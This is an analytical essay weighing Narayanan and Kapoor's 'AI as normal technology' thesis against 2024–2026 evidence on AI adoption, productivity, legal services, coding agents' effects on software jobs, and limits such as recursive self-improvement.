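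In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had graduated from its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, up from 56% two years earlier, but only 18% of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners sought out training, so they are probably keener on new methods than most. Even so, 84% of the users reported no change in their workforce.

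In McKinsey's 2026 survey, as summarised in Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026*, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Only 37% of all respondents reported any positive effect on operating profit, a share that McKinsey's own *The state of AI in 2026* gives as unchanged. "Scaling" is a vague term, and neither question measured the size of the effect. Still, a rise in the use of agents without a rise in the share reporting higher profit is what one would expect if the gains came only after companies reorganised, or if they never came at all.

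In the same survey, about a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build its own with coding agents. Narayanan had speculated about this change, which may be a sign that adaptation has begun.

### Did computers and the internet spread more slowly?

Measured by number of users, AI has spread quickly. The Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs* (2024) reported on the first survey by Bick and colleagues, which found that nearly 40% of Americans had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. Only 20% had adopted the personal computer three years after its first mass-market version. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* places AI's spread ahead of that of most technologies in history, using a chart of the share of American households with each technology, from electricity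 to the internet.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object that comparing AI adoption with PC adoption leaves out cost and intensity of use. A computer was a major purchase, but anyone with a computer or phone can try a chatbot for free. They conclude that AI adoption may even have been "much slower than PC adoption", depending on the measure.

For example, suppose a fifth of adults own a computer and use it for ten hours a week, while two fifths use a chatbot for one hour. AI then has twice as many users, but computers get five times as many hours of use. The essay doesn't give the hours of use for early computer owners, however, so it shows that AI's record for speed is unproven, but not that AI spread more slowly.

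The objection about cost is also weaker than it looks, because high prices helped slow the spread of computers, and removing an obstacle to diffusion speeds it up. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this in the guide. People who came to the internet in the 1990s typically heard about it, tried it at work or at a friend's house, and bought a computer and a slow connection some years later. They learned to use it while prices fell and websites multiplied. By contrast, new AI capabilities are available immediately, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor first dismissed the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast as a bias, but later wrote that they had been wrong. They still think instant access has made diffusion only "slightly faster", because learning and reorganisation take as long as before.

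Narayanan and Kapoor promised a full analysis of diffusion speed in the guide. A year later, their list of their most important essays did not include one.

The internet is in some ways a better precedent than the computer. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan predicts that generative AI will be involved in most knowledge work, as the internet is today, though the internet's role would once have sounded crazy. He adds that over a few decades the internet devastated some professions, helped people in most others and had only small effects on productivity. Even if nearly every office worker used AI, that would therefore not contradict him unless it raised output much faster than the internet did.

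### What would the hours saved do to productivity?

Bick and colleagues ask people who used AI in the past week how much longer the same work would have taken without it. In their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the time saved rose from 1.4% of all work hours in the last quarter of 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

| Step | Result for spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hours with AI assistance, out of every 100 worked | 6.3 |
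| Extra hours people would have needed without AI | 2.2 |
| Time saved per assisted hour (2.2 ÷ 6.3) | about 21 minutes |
| Gain in output per hour if people put all the saved time to work | about 2.2% |
| Gain on the survey authors' more cautious conversion | about 1.8% |

The last step uses the ratio from an earlier estimate by the survey's researchers. According to Vistage, they calculated that saving 1.6% of work hours implied a productivity gain of up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. At the same ratio, saving 2.2% implies a gain of about 1.8%. The 2025 essay converted its range of 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours into a gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which assumes that each assisted hour is 25% more productive. As a cross-check, applying that assumption to 6.3% of hours gives a gain of about 1.6%, nearly twice the largest gain in the essay's range.

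A gain of 1.8% is large for a single technology, but it was spread over three and a half years, or about half a percentage point a year. Productivity growth depends on the increase in hours saved, which rose by only 0.36 percentage points between spring 2025 and spring 2026. That would add about 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in an economy where output per hour normally grows by 2% a year.

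The estimate could easily be too high, because people are guessing how much time they save and some may spend it on breaks instead of more work. It could also be too low, because the survey's highest answer is "more than 4" hours a week. Someone whose agents did several days' work would give the same answer as someone who saved five hours.

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is again about half a point a year. The workers' reports and the executives' can both be right, since a manager can easily miss a 2% saving spread over a whole staff.

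National figures did not show a sharp change either. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their May 2026 essay on government intervention, cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed that American economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. Thompson accepts their account of the labour market but disagrees with them about safety. But averages can hide losses among particular groups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

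Ordinary national figures are also what the *AI 2027* authors expect at this stage, so they can't decide between the two views.

### Why AI may not make legal services cheaper

Law is a useful test because legal work is largely reading and writing, which language models do well. GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that better models will not by themselves lower the price of what clients want, such as a settled dispute or a completed deal. They identify three obstacles to lower prices.

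American states forbid people without a licence to apply the law to someone's particular circumstances, and it is unclear how these rules apply to AI. LegalZoom, which automates routine documents such as trademark filings, has faced lawsuits over the rules since at least 2011. In New York, a non-profit called Upsolve wanted to train volunteers to help people answer debt-collection suits. More than 70% of defendants in such suits lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. A federal judge allowed the scheme, but an appeals court overturned the order. An organisation that offered the same help through a chatbot would run a similar legal risk.

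The second obstacle is that litigation is adversarial. If both sides can write twice as many motions, neither gains an advantage and both may pay as much as before. Curl and colleagues compare this with the move to digital documents in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant records. Search software could have made discovery cheaper, but lawyers demanded more documents from their opponents or sent them large numbers of irrelevant ones. Among Fortune 200 companies, average yearly spending on large cases rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Deals outside court can also generate more paperwork. Merger agreements, for example, grew from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016.

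Even if legal work became almost free, judges would still have to decide cases and clients would still have to understand their contracts. Curl and two colleagues cite an estimate that AI could increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Courts would then have to make people wait, hire more judges or delegate more decisions. The three writers want people to remain involved, which they acknowledge is a value judgement.

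The argument about rivalry is the most original part of the paper. It differs from the claim that diffusion is slow, because clients might see no benefit even if every law firm adopted AI next year. It is also hard to prove, because the evidence on discovery is limited, by the paper's own account, and the companies' costs could have risen because they fought bigger cases.

The argument works less well for people who have no lawyer. Someone who would otherwise ignore a debt-collection suit isn't in an arms race, and can ask a general chatbot how to respond without waiting for a law firm or a regulator. Curl and colleagues accept that rivalry doesn't affect work such as estate planning. They also see savings in office work, since a 2017 study found that lawyers spent only 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day on billable work.

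Arizona and Utah both relaxed their rules on who may own a legal business. Arizona's programme grew from 19 approved organisations to 136 between 2022 and 2025, while Utah's shrank from 39 to 11 after its supreme court raised the requirements. The contrast supports the view in "AI as Normal Technology" that institutions shape what technology does. But Arizona's growth took three years, so institutional change need not take decades once a court allows it.

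### Has AI already broken the historical pattern?

The strongest evidence of AI's spread is the money people spend on it. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) gives the latest figure, which is uncertain because it comes from unnamed sources. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), cited a source who put annualised revenue at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, above $65 billion.

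Revenue is stronger evidence than a count of users. People who open a chatbot once rarely pay for it, and companies that buy AI by the amount they use pay more as they use it more deeply. Revenue therefore captures some of the intensity that Kapoor and Narayanan say the user counts leave out. It may also capture work that surveys of hours miss, because an agent can run all night without adding to anyone's assisted hours. Given this and AI's rapid rise among large firms, one can argue that AI has passed in a few years through stages that took electric motors decades. If so, the last stage may also be shorter than it was for electric motors.

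One reply is that the revenue is still small relative to the economy. The two companies' reported revenues total about $135 billion a year, less than half of one percent of an American economy of more than $30 trillion, and some of that money comes from abroad. Much of the growth may also come from one profession. Narayanan told Persuasion in 2026 that adoption had been fastest in software engineering. Spending by programmers is weak evidence of adoption in courts or hospitals. Customers can also spend heavily on experiments that they later drop. A scholar of technology argues in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) that hype drives experiments but that people keep only the tools they find useful. He calls the adoption of generative AI so far completely normal, "and boring even".

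The reply about size won't hold for long if revenue keeps tripling. Two more years at that rate would bring it to about 4% of the American economy, and firms would be unlikely to keep paying so much for tools that did little for them. For now, the surveys support Kapoor and Narayanan on reorganisation, and their critics on the speed of early adoption. The longer-term question remains open because it depends on how the hours saved grow. The share of all work hours saved rose by 0.36 percentage points in the year to spring 2026. It would reach 10% in about 22 years if it kept rising by that amount each year, but in less than nine if it kept rising by the same proportion, about 20% a year.

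## Do coding agents refute the argument or support it?

Narayanan says software engineers have adopted AI faster than any other profession, which makes them the hardest case for a theory of slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, say that the field also has very few regulatory barriers. They still think the case supports their theory, arguing that if AI hasn't caused mass layoffs even in software engineering, most other professions are safer still.

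Nobody disputes that coding agents spread quickly. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports that about a year after its release in early 2025, Claude Code had written or signed more than 5% of the public code changes on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. AI's full share is higher, because developers often submit an agent's work under their own names and many use other tools. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic sells Claude Code and its staff are not typical, but at least one large organisation seems to have handed most of its coding to AI in little more than a year.

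### What engineers do besides writing code

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into three layers, which they call the "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding means framing the problem, specifying what the software must do, and planning. Executing means designing and writing the code. Delivering means testing the result, fitting it into existing systems, maintaining it and answering for it when it fails. Engineers switch between the three throughout a project, and each requires a deep understanding of the code, the business and its surroundings.

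In their view, AI has compressed the middle layer and left the outer two largely unchanged. They cite the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who argued 40 years ago in *No Silver Bullet* that new tools remove only the accidental difficulties of programming, such as clumsy languages. Working out exactly what a program should do is difficult in itself, so Brooks did not expect AI or any other technology to make programmers ten times as productive.

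Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why the outer layers should stay hard to automate even if AI gets much better. To specify a product, engineers have to weigh users' needs, market demand, the organisation's priorities and sometimes regulatory requirements. AI will take over some of these decisions. But once every company can delegate a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives any of them an advantage, so people move on to harder decisions. Because software keeps growing more complex, Narayanan and Kapoor see no end to this process.

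Narayanan and Kapoor argue that today's AI is too unreliable for a team to ship important software that nobody has tested or understood. Even if AI became reliable enough, society could still use law, policy and shared norms to hold people accountable for the product. Engineers would then resemble crane operators, who control the machine that does the lifting.

These reasons are not equally strong. Today's models are unreliable, but better ones may fix that. The argument about competitive advantage explains why people will keep making decisions, but not how many people. Three engineers with coding agents might make all the hard decisions for a product that used to employ thirty. Only the appeal to law and norms holds however capable AI becomes, and it is partly a hope about politics. It also fits awkwardly with the rest of the essay. The authors say that liability law and industry rules already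 do much to keep people in charge of decisions, but they chose software as their test case because it has so few regulatory barriers.

### How much could faster coding speed up a project?

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that execution was "maybe one-third" of software work to begin with. If execution takes a third of a project's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the project takes 2/3 + 1/24, or about 71%, of its former time, so it goes about 1.4 times as fast. If execution took no time, the project would still take two thirds as long as before.

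The share of developers' time spent coding is uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper that found estimates from 9% to 61% in earlier studies and added data from about 6,000 developers at Microsoft. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), a technology blogger who summarised their essay, reports that the Microsoft developers spent 15% of a typical day writing or reading code and 14% debugging. The total, 29%, is close to Narayanan's figure of a third.

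| Execution's share of the work | Speed of the whole project if AI executes eight times faster | Speed if execution is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (lowest estimate in the 2019 paper) | 1.09 times | 1.10 times |
| One third (Narayanan) | 1.41 times | 1.50 times |
| 61% (highest estimate in the 2019 paper) | 2.14 times | 2.56 times |

Published estimates of the share of their time that engineers spend coding differ by a factor of nearly seven. At the lowest estimate, a perfect AI programmer would make hardly any difference. At the highest, a team could finish its work in less than half the time, and its employer might well question whether it needed everyone. The conclusion therefore depends far more on how engineers spend their time than on how good the agents are at coding.

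The formula also assumes that deciding and delivering take as long as before. If AI made coding instant and halved the time for everything else, a project would go three times as fast. The developer Simon Willison gives some reason to think this could happen. In a post also titled *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Willison (2026) agrees that his value comes from his deep understanding of a problem, but he finds that AI helps him with deciding and verifying too. Narayanan thinks the outer layers may be growing instead, and Willison's experience also supports this view. According to the June essay, supervising agents leaves Willison mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning.

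### What 100,000 developers produced with AI

The best evidence for the three-layer model comes from Demirer and colleagues, who followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three successive kinds of AI tools. Autocomplete, from 2022, suggests code while the developer types. Interactive agents, from early 2025, edit and run code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, which followed a few months later, take a whole task and report back when they finish.

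Developers tend to try a new tool when they are about to do a lot of coding, which could make any tool look effective. The researchers therefore compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. They measured the difference 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, and made the same comparison for tools without AI. Developers who bought GitHub's paid plan showed no lasting increase in activity, and those who adopted Docker, a program for packaging software, made about 23% more code changes. The increase for interactive agents was 109%, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of it.

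The researchers measured output at six stages, including commits (saved bundles of code changes), pull requests (requests for colleagues to review a set of changes and merge them into the main program), and releases (finished versions for people to use).

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
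| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

The table shows why reports of the study differ. Wladawsky-Berger gives 741% more code and 20% more releases, the figures for interactive agents alone. In their June essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give an eightfold increase in code and 30% more releases. They seem to have taken the code figure from interactive agents and the release figure from all the tools together. The code figure for all the tools is 17 times, so their mistake made the contrast between code and releases look smaller than it was.

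The 30% figure also includes no contribution from autonomous agents. The researchers did not estimate their effect because these agents could not publish a release themselves. But an agent could write half of a new version that a person then publishes, so the true effect on releases could be higher.

A pull request is a proposed code change that reviewers may reject or send back, and one release may combine dozens of pull requests. Autonomous agents open their own, so the count rises before anyone has decided whether the work is good. A company that reports two or three times as many pull requests per developer may have shipped only slightly more software.

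Releases are an imperfect measure. Most developers in the study had published none in the weeks before they adopted AI, so the researchers had to leave them out of this part of the analysis. The gain also varied greatly between products. Claude Code's users published 29% more releases, while users of GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex published hardly any more than before. The data cover only public projects, although most commercial software is private. The researchers also couldn't directly measure whether the software had improved, so a team that used AI to make each release twice as good would look no more productive.

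### Is there a ceiling on what more code can achieve?

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor *G* and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by

[*θG*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and *σ* measures how easily that output can substitute for human effort. If *σ* is above 1, enough code can make up for a shortage of reviewers, but if it is below 1, code and reviewers have to increase together. The autocomplete results are best fit by *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, which makes *ρ* = −3.

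With these values, even an infinite amount of code would raise the number of files by only 59%, because *G*^−3 falls to zero and 0.25^(−1/3) is about 1.59. For the later stages, the same calculation gives ceilings of 32% for commits, 20% for pull requests, 14% for projects and 9% for releases. A tool that only writes code could therefore do little to increase the output of finished software, however good it became, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in mathematical form.

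Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, which already exceeds that ceiling. In the model, this is possible only if they helped with later stages as well as with the code. Demirer and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the middle stages, where agents achieved much more than expected from the autocomplete results. They think the human bottleneck is moving closer to the finished product as the tools improve, and that the gap between code and releases may narrow.

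The model is highly simplified, as its makers say, and two numbers fitted to one early tool are weak evidence. But Narayanan and Kapoor cite this study to support their claim that the outer layers resist automation "in a way that will not be overcome by capability improvements alone". The study supports their view of how large the bottleneck has been so far, but it also gives some evidence against their claim that it will last.

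### Do agents save experienced developers any time?

Trials with individual developers have given conflicting results. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive. Demirer and colleagues cite it alongside other studies of agents, which found gains of 35% to 40%.

METR's result is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026. Among the earliest Claude Code users in the GitHub study, the gain in commits steadied in mid-2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Autocomplete users saw no such rise in 2022, when the model behind their tool stayed the same. This suggests that better models, not just practice, made the difference. The GitHub results are provisional for the same reason, as the study's data on developers end in March 2026 and several stronger models have come out since.

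Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on a distinction between two ways of using an agent. In *vibe coding*, a person tells the agent what to build and accepts the result without reading the code. In *agentic engineering*, a trained engineer directs the agent, checks its work and remains responsible for it. Many projects fall between the two. Narayanan and Kapoor think people who predict the end of software engineering as a profession have mistaken vibe coding for the whole job.

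They cite as evidence SWE-chat, a dataset of coding-agent sessions that open-source developers agreed to let researchers log. The developers saved only 44% of the code that agents produced. Vibe-coded changes introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of changes that people made alone. Developers also asked agents to explain existing code more often than to write new code (19% of cases versus 13%).

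The authors warn that these volunteers may not be typical. The findings are also mixed. An agent that explains unfamiliar code is helping with understanding, which is the human foundation of the whole job in the three-layer model. Throwing away 56% of the code is wasteful only if it took much time or money to produce, and with an agent it may not have.

### Are companies replacing engineers with AI?

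In 2026 several technology companies mentioned AI when they announced large layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the layoffs and found other causes for each. Block, a financial technology company, cut 4,000 jobs in February after its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI allowed smaller teams. But the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April and said AI was writing 65% of its new code, but an activist investor had been demanding savings. The cuts included 150 jobs of many kinds in Snap's augmented-reality division. If Snap had been replacing programmers with AI, it would presumably have cut programmers in every division. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, its chief executive denied that AI had anything to do with it.

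Narayanan and Kapoor say they did not select these cases to suit their argument. Kapoor said they had examined "over half a dozen" in an NPR interview, KALW's *Computer scientist on why he believes mass layoffs due to AI is a 'convenient excuse'* (2026). These cases are enough to show that companies exaggerate AI's role, but too few to estimate how many layoffs AI causes.

Since March 2025, New York has asked firms that report mass layoffs to tick a box if technological innovation or automation was a reason. More than 160 companies filed in the first full year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had, and its layoffs affected 46 of the about 25,000 workers in the filings, or roughly 0.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that firms may under-report, because ticking the box could bring bad publicity and leaving it empty carries little risk.

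A survey the authors cite is less reassuring than they make it sound. Of more than 1,000 executives around the world, only 2% had made large staff cuts because of AI they had put to use, but 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% had made smaller ones. The authors take this as proof that executives have believed a misleading story. They may be right, but people still lost their jobs because of AI, or at least because of what their employers believed about it, and a theory of AI's effects on society has to count those losses.

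Layoffs are in any case a poor measure of AI's effect on employment, as the authors point out. A company that fires experienced staff has to pay severance and loses the people who know how its systems work. It can reach the same size in a few years by not replacing people who leave. The New York filings are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear, because companies don't have to report positions they leave unfilled.

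### Slower hiring, and who bears it

The number of software jobs is still growing. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, counts a record 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026. That is over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared, or growth of about 5% a year.

The profession might have grown faster without AI. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve, found that employment growth in programming-heavy jobs slowed sharply after ChatGPT's release. Technology companies were struggling for other reasons at the time, including higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom. To account for this, the economists calculated how many coders there would be if each industry had changed in size as it did but kept the same share of coders, according to The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved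 since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*. Actual growth was about three percentage points a year lower than in that calculation.

Crane and Soto found that the number of coders was still rising, though The Decoder describes their finding as a fall in employment. The three percentage points are the gap between actual annual growth and the growth they would have expected. Over three years, that adds up to roughly 9% fewer jobs than expected, a large effect given that it hardly appears in the layoff records.

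It is less clear how much of the gap AI caused. The slowdown began around the end of 2022, more than two years before coding agents came into wide use. The calculation removes the effect of shrinking industries, but it can't remove a shock that hit coders in particular. If companies hired too many programmers during the pandemic, as Kapoor says many did, they would have hired fewer afterwards even without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the data also leave out the self-employed. They infer that employment is probably healthier than it looks, since AI makes it easier to start a business. That is possible, but nobody has shown that the missing coders started businesses.

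When companies hire less, people looking for a first job suffer most. This fits the gap Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found between young workers in jobs exposed to AI and their peers. The trade press reports a similar divide. The head of Salesforce says in ITPro's *Marc Benioff thinks AI isn't quite ready to replace software engineers* that leading AI companies are still hiring many engineers. He estimates that AI has made his own 15,000 engineers more than 30% more productive, but not 100%. The article also cites the research firm IDC's warning that entry-level jobs will be among the hardest hit. Desikan (2026) argues in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* that the developers who benefit tend to be senior and to live in richer countries.

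The three-layer model would predict this. Beginners mostly do execution work, which is how they learn to decide and deliver. A reader of the June essay commented that if companies stop hiring juniors, there won't be enough senior engineers in five years. The authors accept that individual careers may be disrupted even if total demand stays strong. They promised a second essay on how employer, location, seniority and speed of adaptation would affect who gains and who loses.

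Their own history of the profession also includes workers who lost out. More than twenty years ago, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics began counting programmers, who mainly write code, separately from software engineers, who handle all three layers. The number of programming jobs has been shrinking ever since, and they pay much less than software engineering jobs. So people whose work was nearly all execution lost their jobs to better tools and other changes. The claim that AI won't replace software engineers holds partly because it leaves those people out.

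### Will cheaper software mean more engineers?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and suggest that AI may increase the demand for engineers. They expect people to buy a lot more software as it becomes cheaper to make. Since AI can't replace engineers, producing that software would require more of them.

Whether coding agents increase the number of engineering jobs depends on how much more software people buy as it gets cheaper. Suppose AI makes engineers 1.4 times as productive and the price of software falls to match. If customers buy twice as much software, companies will need 43% more engineers (2 ÷ 1.4). If customers buy only 20% more, companies will need 14% fewer. Farming jobs fell as productivity rose because people can eat only so much. The authors think software is different, noting that American programming jobs grew from almost none in 1950 to millions while each generation of tools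 made the work easier.

That history is encouraging but hard to interpret, because over the same decades computers became much cheaper and spread to offices, homes and pockets. That would have increased demand for software even if programming had never become easier. The authors don't estimate how strongly demand responds to price alone.

Early evidence from app stores goes against the optimists' view. Demirer and colleagues found that 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month before agents spread, and about 100,000 appeared in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores they studied. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

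Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a footnote that consumer apps compete for a fixed amount of attention, whereas businesses could still turn many more of their processes into software. This distinction is reasonable, and most engineers already work for companies outside the software industry. But the GitHub study did not cover software that companies build for internal use, so its data can't show whether demand there is rising. Some organisations in McKinsey's survey chose to build software instead of buying it, which hints that it is, but this may only move engineers' jobs from software companies to their customers.

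The authors also reject the idea that lawyers or accountants will write their own software once AI handles the code. They note that people expected the same of FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and it never happened, because the hard part was judgement more than learning a language. But if judgement is the hard part, a lawyer's judgement about legal software may matter more than an engineer's. The engineer still knows how to keep the system secure and working for thousands of users, which matters for a commercial product but not for a tool that one office uses. The authors admit that the dispute may be about who counts as an engineer.

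Their explanations for the survival of jobs also weaken each other. If deciding and delivering limit the pace, AI makes software only slightly cheaper, which gives demand little reason to surge. Software can become cheap enough for demand to surge only once AI has overcome those limits. Each explanation could protect jobs in its own circumstances, but rising demand would have to offset a much larger gain in productivity. If engineers became five times as productive, people would have to want five times as much software just to keep employment level.

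In the keynote, Narayanan said that the data completely contradict people who say tenfold productivity would require only a tenth of the engineers. But nobody has measured a tenfold productivity gain in finished software, so the data contradict only the assumption that engineers are already ten times as productive.

### Radiologists and translators

Kapoor and Narayanan often compare engineers with radiologists. About a decade ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists has since grown, and Kapoor says there is now a global shortage. Narayanan adds that radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically, and that cheaper and faster scans create more demand for their work.

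He considers translation an even more striking case. AI translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, and official forecasts show little change over the next ten years. One reason he gives is that there is no limit to how much people could translate, or into how many languages.

Translation is a better comparison for software than radiology. A hospital can't let a program sign a diagnosis, so radiologists may have kept their jobs as much because of medical law as because of the limits of AI. Anyone can publish a machine translation, so if cheap AI were enough to eliminate a lightly regulated profession, translators should have been the first to lose their jobs. Still, the number of translators could stay stable while their pay falls or their work shifts from translating texts to correcting a machine's drafts. Narayanan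 would probably accept this, since he expects the content of most jobs to change radically.

The comparisons also expose a weakness in the argument that other professions are safer than software. Those professions may have more legal protection, but many have less room for demand to grow. A company that might want ten times as much software won't want ten times as many tax returns. If AI shortened most of an accountant's work, accountants would depend on regulation and accountability, rather than rising demand, to protect their jobs.

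### Has the claim changed?

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI would spread slowly. In June 2026 they argued that it would not replace software engineers, in an essay whose title uses "won't" without giving a date. These claims are different, because AI could take fifty years to spread and still eventually replace everyone, or spread within a year without replacing anyone. The June essay mostly defends the second claim, in a field where the first had become harder to defend.

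Coding agents also fit much of the original 2025 essay. It predicted that more and more human work would consist of controlling AI, which is a fair description of an engineer who spends the day supervising agents. It also treated early adoption and adaptation as separate stages. So far, coding agents support the argument on the size of the gains. Programmers wrote 17 times as much code but published 30% more software, which fits the essay's account of electric factories.

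Coding agents count against the argument about the speed of adoption, or at least narrow it. A profession can adopt a product in about a year if the product is cheap, needs no official approval and produces work that people can test quickly. Software may be unusual in meeting all these conditions, but it isn't the only field that does. The authors can still expect slow adoption in hospitals and courts, which the original essay emphasized most, but they can no longer assume it for office work in general.

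Narayanan and Kapoor also now have two explanations for why the gains are small, and they imply different futures. If companies have gained little because they haven't yet reorganised, as with the first electric motors, the gains should become much larger once they do. If they have gained little because deciding and delivering will always need people, reorganising will help much less. Narayanan used both explanations in the same keynote, where he predicted that work will look fundamentally different in a couple of decades and said that the outer layers are not shrinking. Both can be true if people use the abundance of code to build things nobody would attempt today. But then most of the disruption to engineers' jobs is still to come, and we can't tell from the steady employment figures of 2026 how it will turn out.

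## Where do the authors say the diffusion argument stops applying?

Narayanan and Kapoor name two limits to the argument that AI's effects will be slow because organisations take time to change. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The other is misuse, because a criminal or a hostile state can use a new AI capability without reorganising an industry first.

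Narayanan addressed self-improvement in his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He and Kapoor had been vaguer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, writing only that if their scenario came true, people would be better able to prepare for "whatever comes next".

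The exception for self-improving AI seems to conflict with the original essay, which claimed that the effects would be slow even if AI methods improved without limit. If that claim is right, self-improvement needs no exception, because it only makes methods improve faster. An exception makes sense only if self-improving AI might also remove the barriers outside the laboratory. Narayanan doubts that it would, and he spends a large part of the keynote explaining why.

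### Four kinds of progress

Narayanan takes AI companies seriously when they say they are racing towards recursive self-improvement. He asked his audience to suppose that one of them succeeds within a year. He thinks artificial general intelligence and then superintelligence would not necessarily follow, though many people in AI assume they would, almost automatically. In *What will be left for us to work on?* he calls that assumption "a little bit silly" because it conflates four kinds of progress, none of which implies any of the others.

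| Kind of progress | What it means | What Narayanan expects |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | An AI system builds its own successor | Companies can achieve it in the laboratory |
| Humanlike AI | AI matches people across many mental abilities, including creativity | It is still a very long way off |
| Economically transformative AI | AI can do a wide range of valuable work | It will come over a couple of decades, whatever the next model can do |
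| Superintelligence | AI far exceeds what people can do | Many tasks have limits that no AI can pass, and on the rest people who use AI can stay ahead |

He agrees with people who say that AGI is already here, if they mean that today's models could transform the economy without getting any better. Barriers such as regulation and poor reliability hold the models back, and he expects people to remove these barriers gradually as they use AI. For the same reason, he rejects the idea of a race between countries to reach AGI.

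Narayanan uses weather forecasting as an example of a limit on superintelligence. Small errors in today's measurements grow until a forecast is useless, so no system could predict the weather precisely a year ahead. The example extends the original essay's argument about forecasting and persuasion, but the persuasion experiments of 2026 suggest that he and Kapoor have set at least one such limit too low.

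Self-improvement ranges from modest to ambitious. At the modest end, a language model suggests many small changes to how developers train another model, and a program tests each change and keeps the ones that work. Narayanan calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning the automatic tuning of settings, which researchers have done for years. At the ambitious end, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI.

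Separating the four works well for modest forms of self-improvement. But a system that could replace every AI researcher would need the creativity and judgement that Narayanan lists under humanlike AI, at least in that field. It could presumably also work on AI's unreliability, which he considers one of the main barriers to economic change, though it could not shorten a clinical trial or amend a law. He is therefore right that self-improvement doesn't logically imply the other three, but that leaves open how much it would speed them up.

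### Why it matters whether a computer can check the work

Narayanan expects something closer to the modest end because AI is much better at tasks whose results a program can check. A developer can measure how fast a model runs, keep the changes that make it faster, and repeat the process thousands of times. He therefore thinks self-improvement could soon bring large gains in speed and efficiency. But nobody has a clear test for creativity, and scientists don't understand human creativity well enough to write one.

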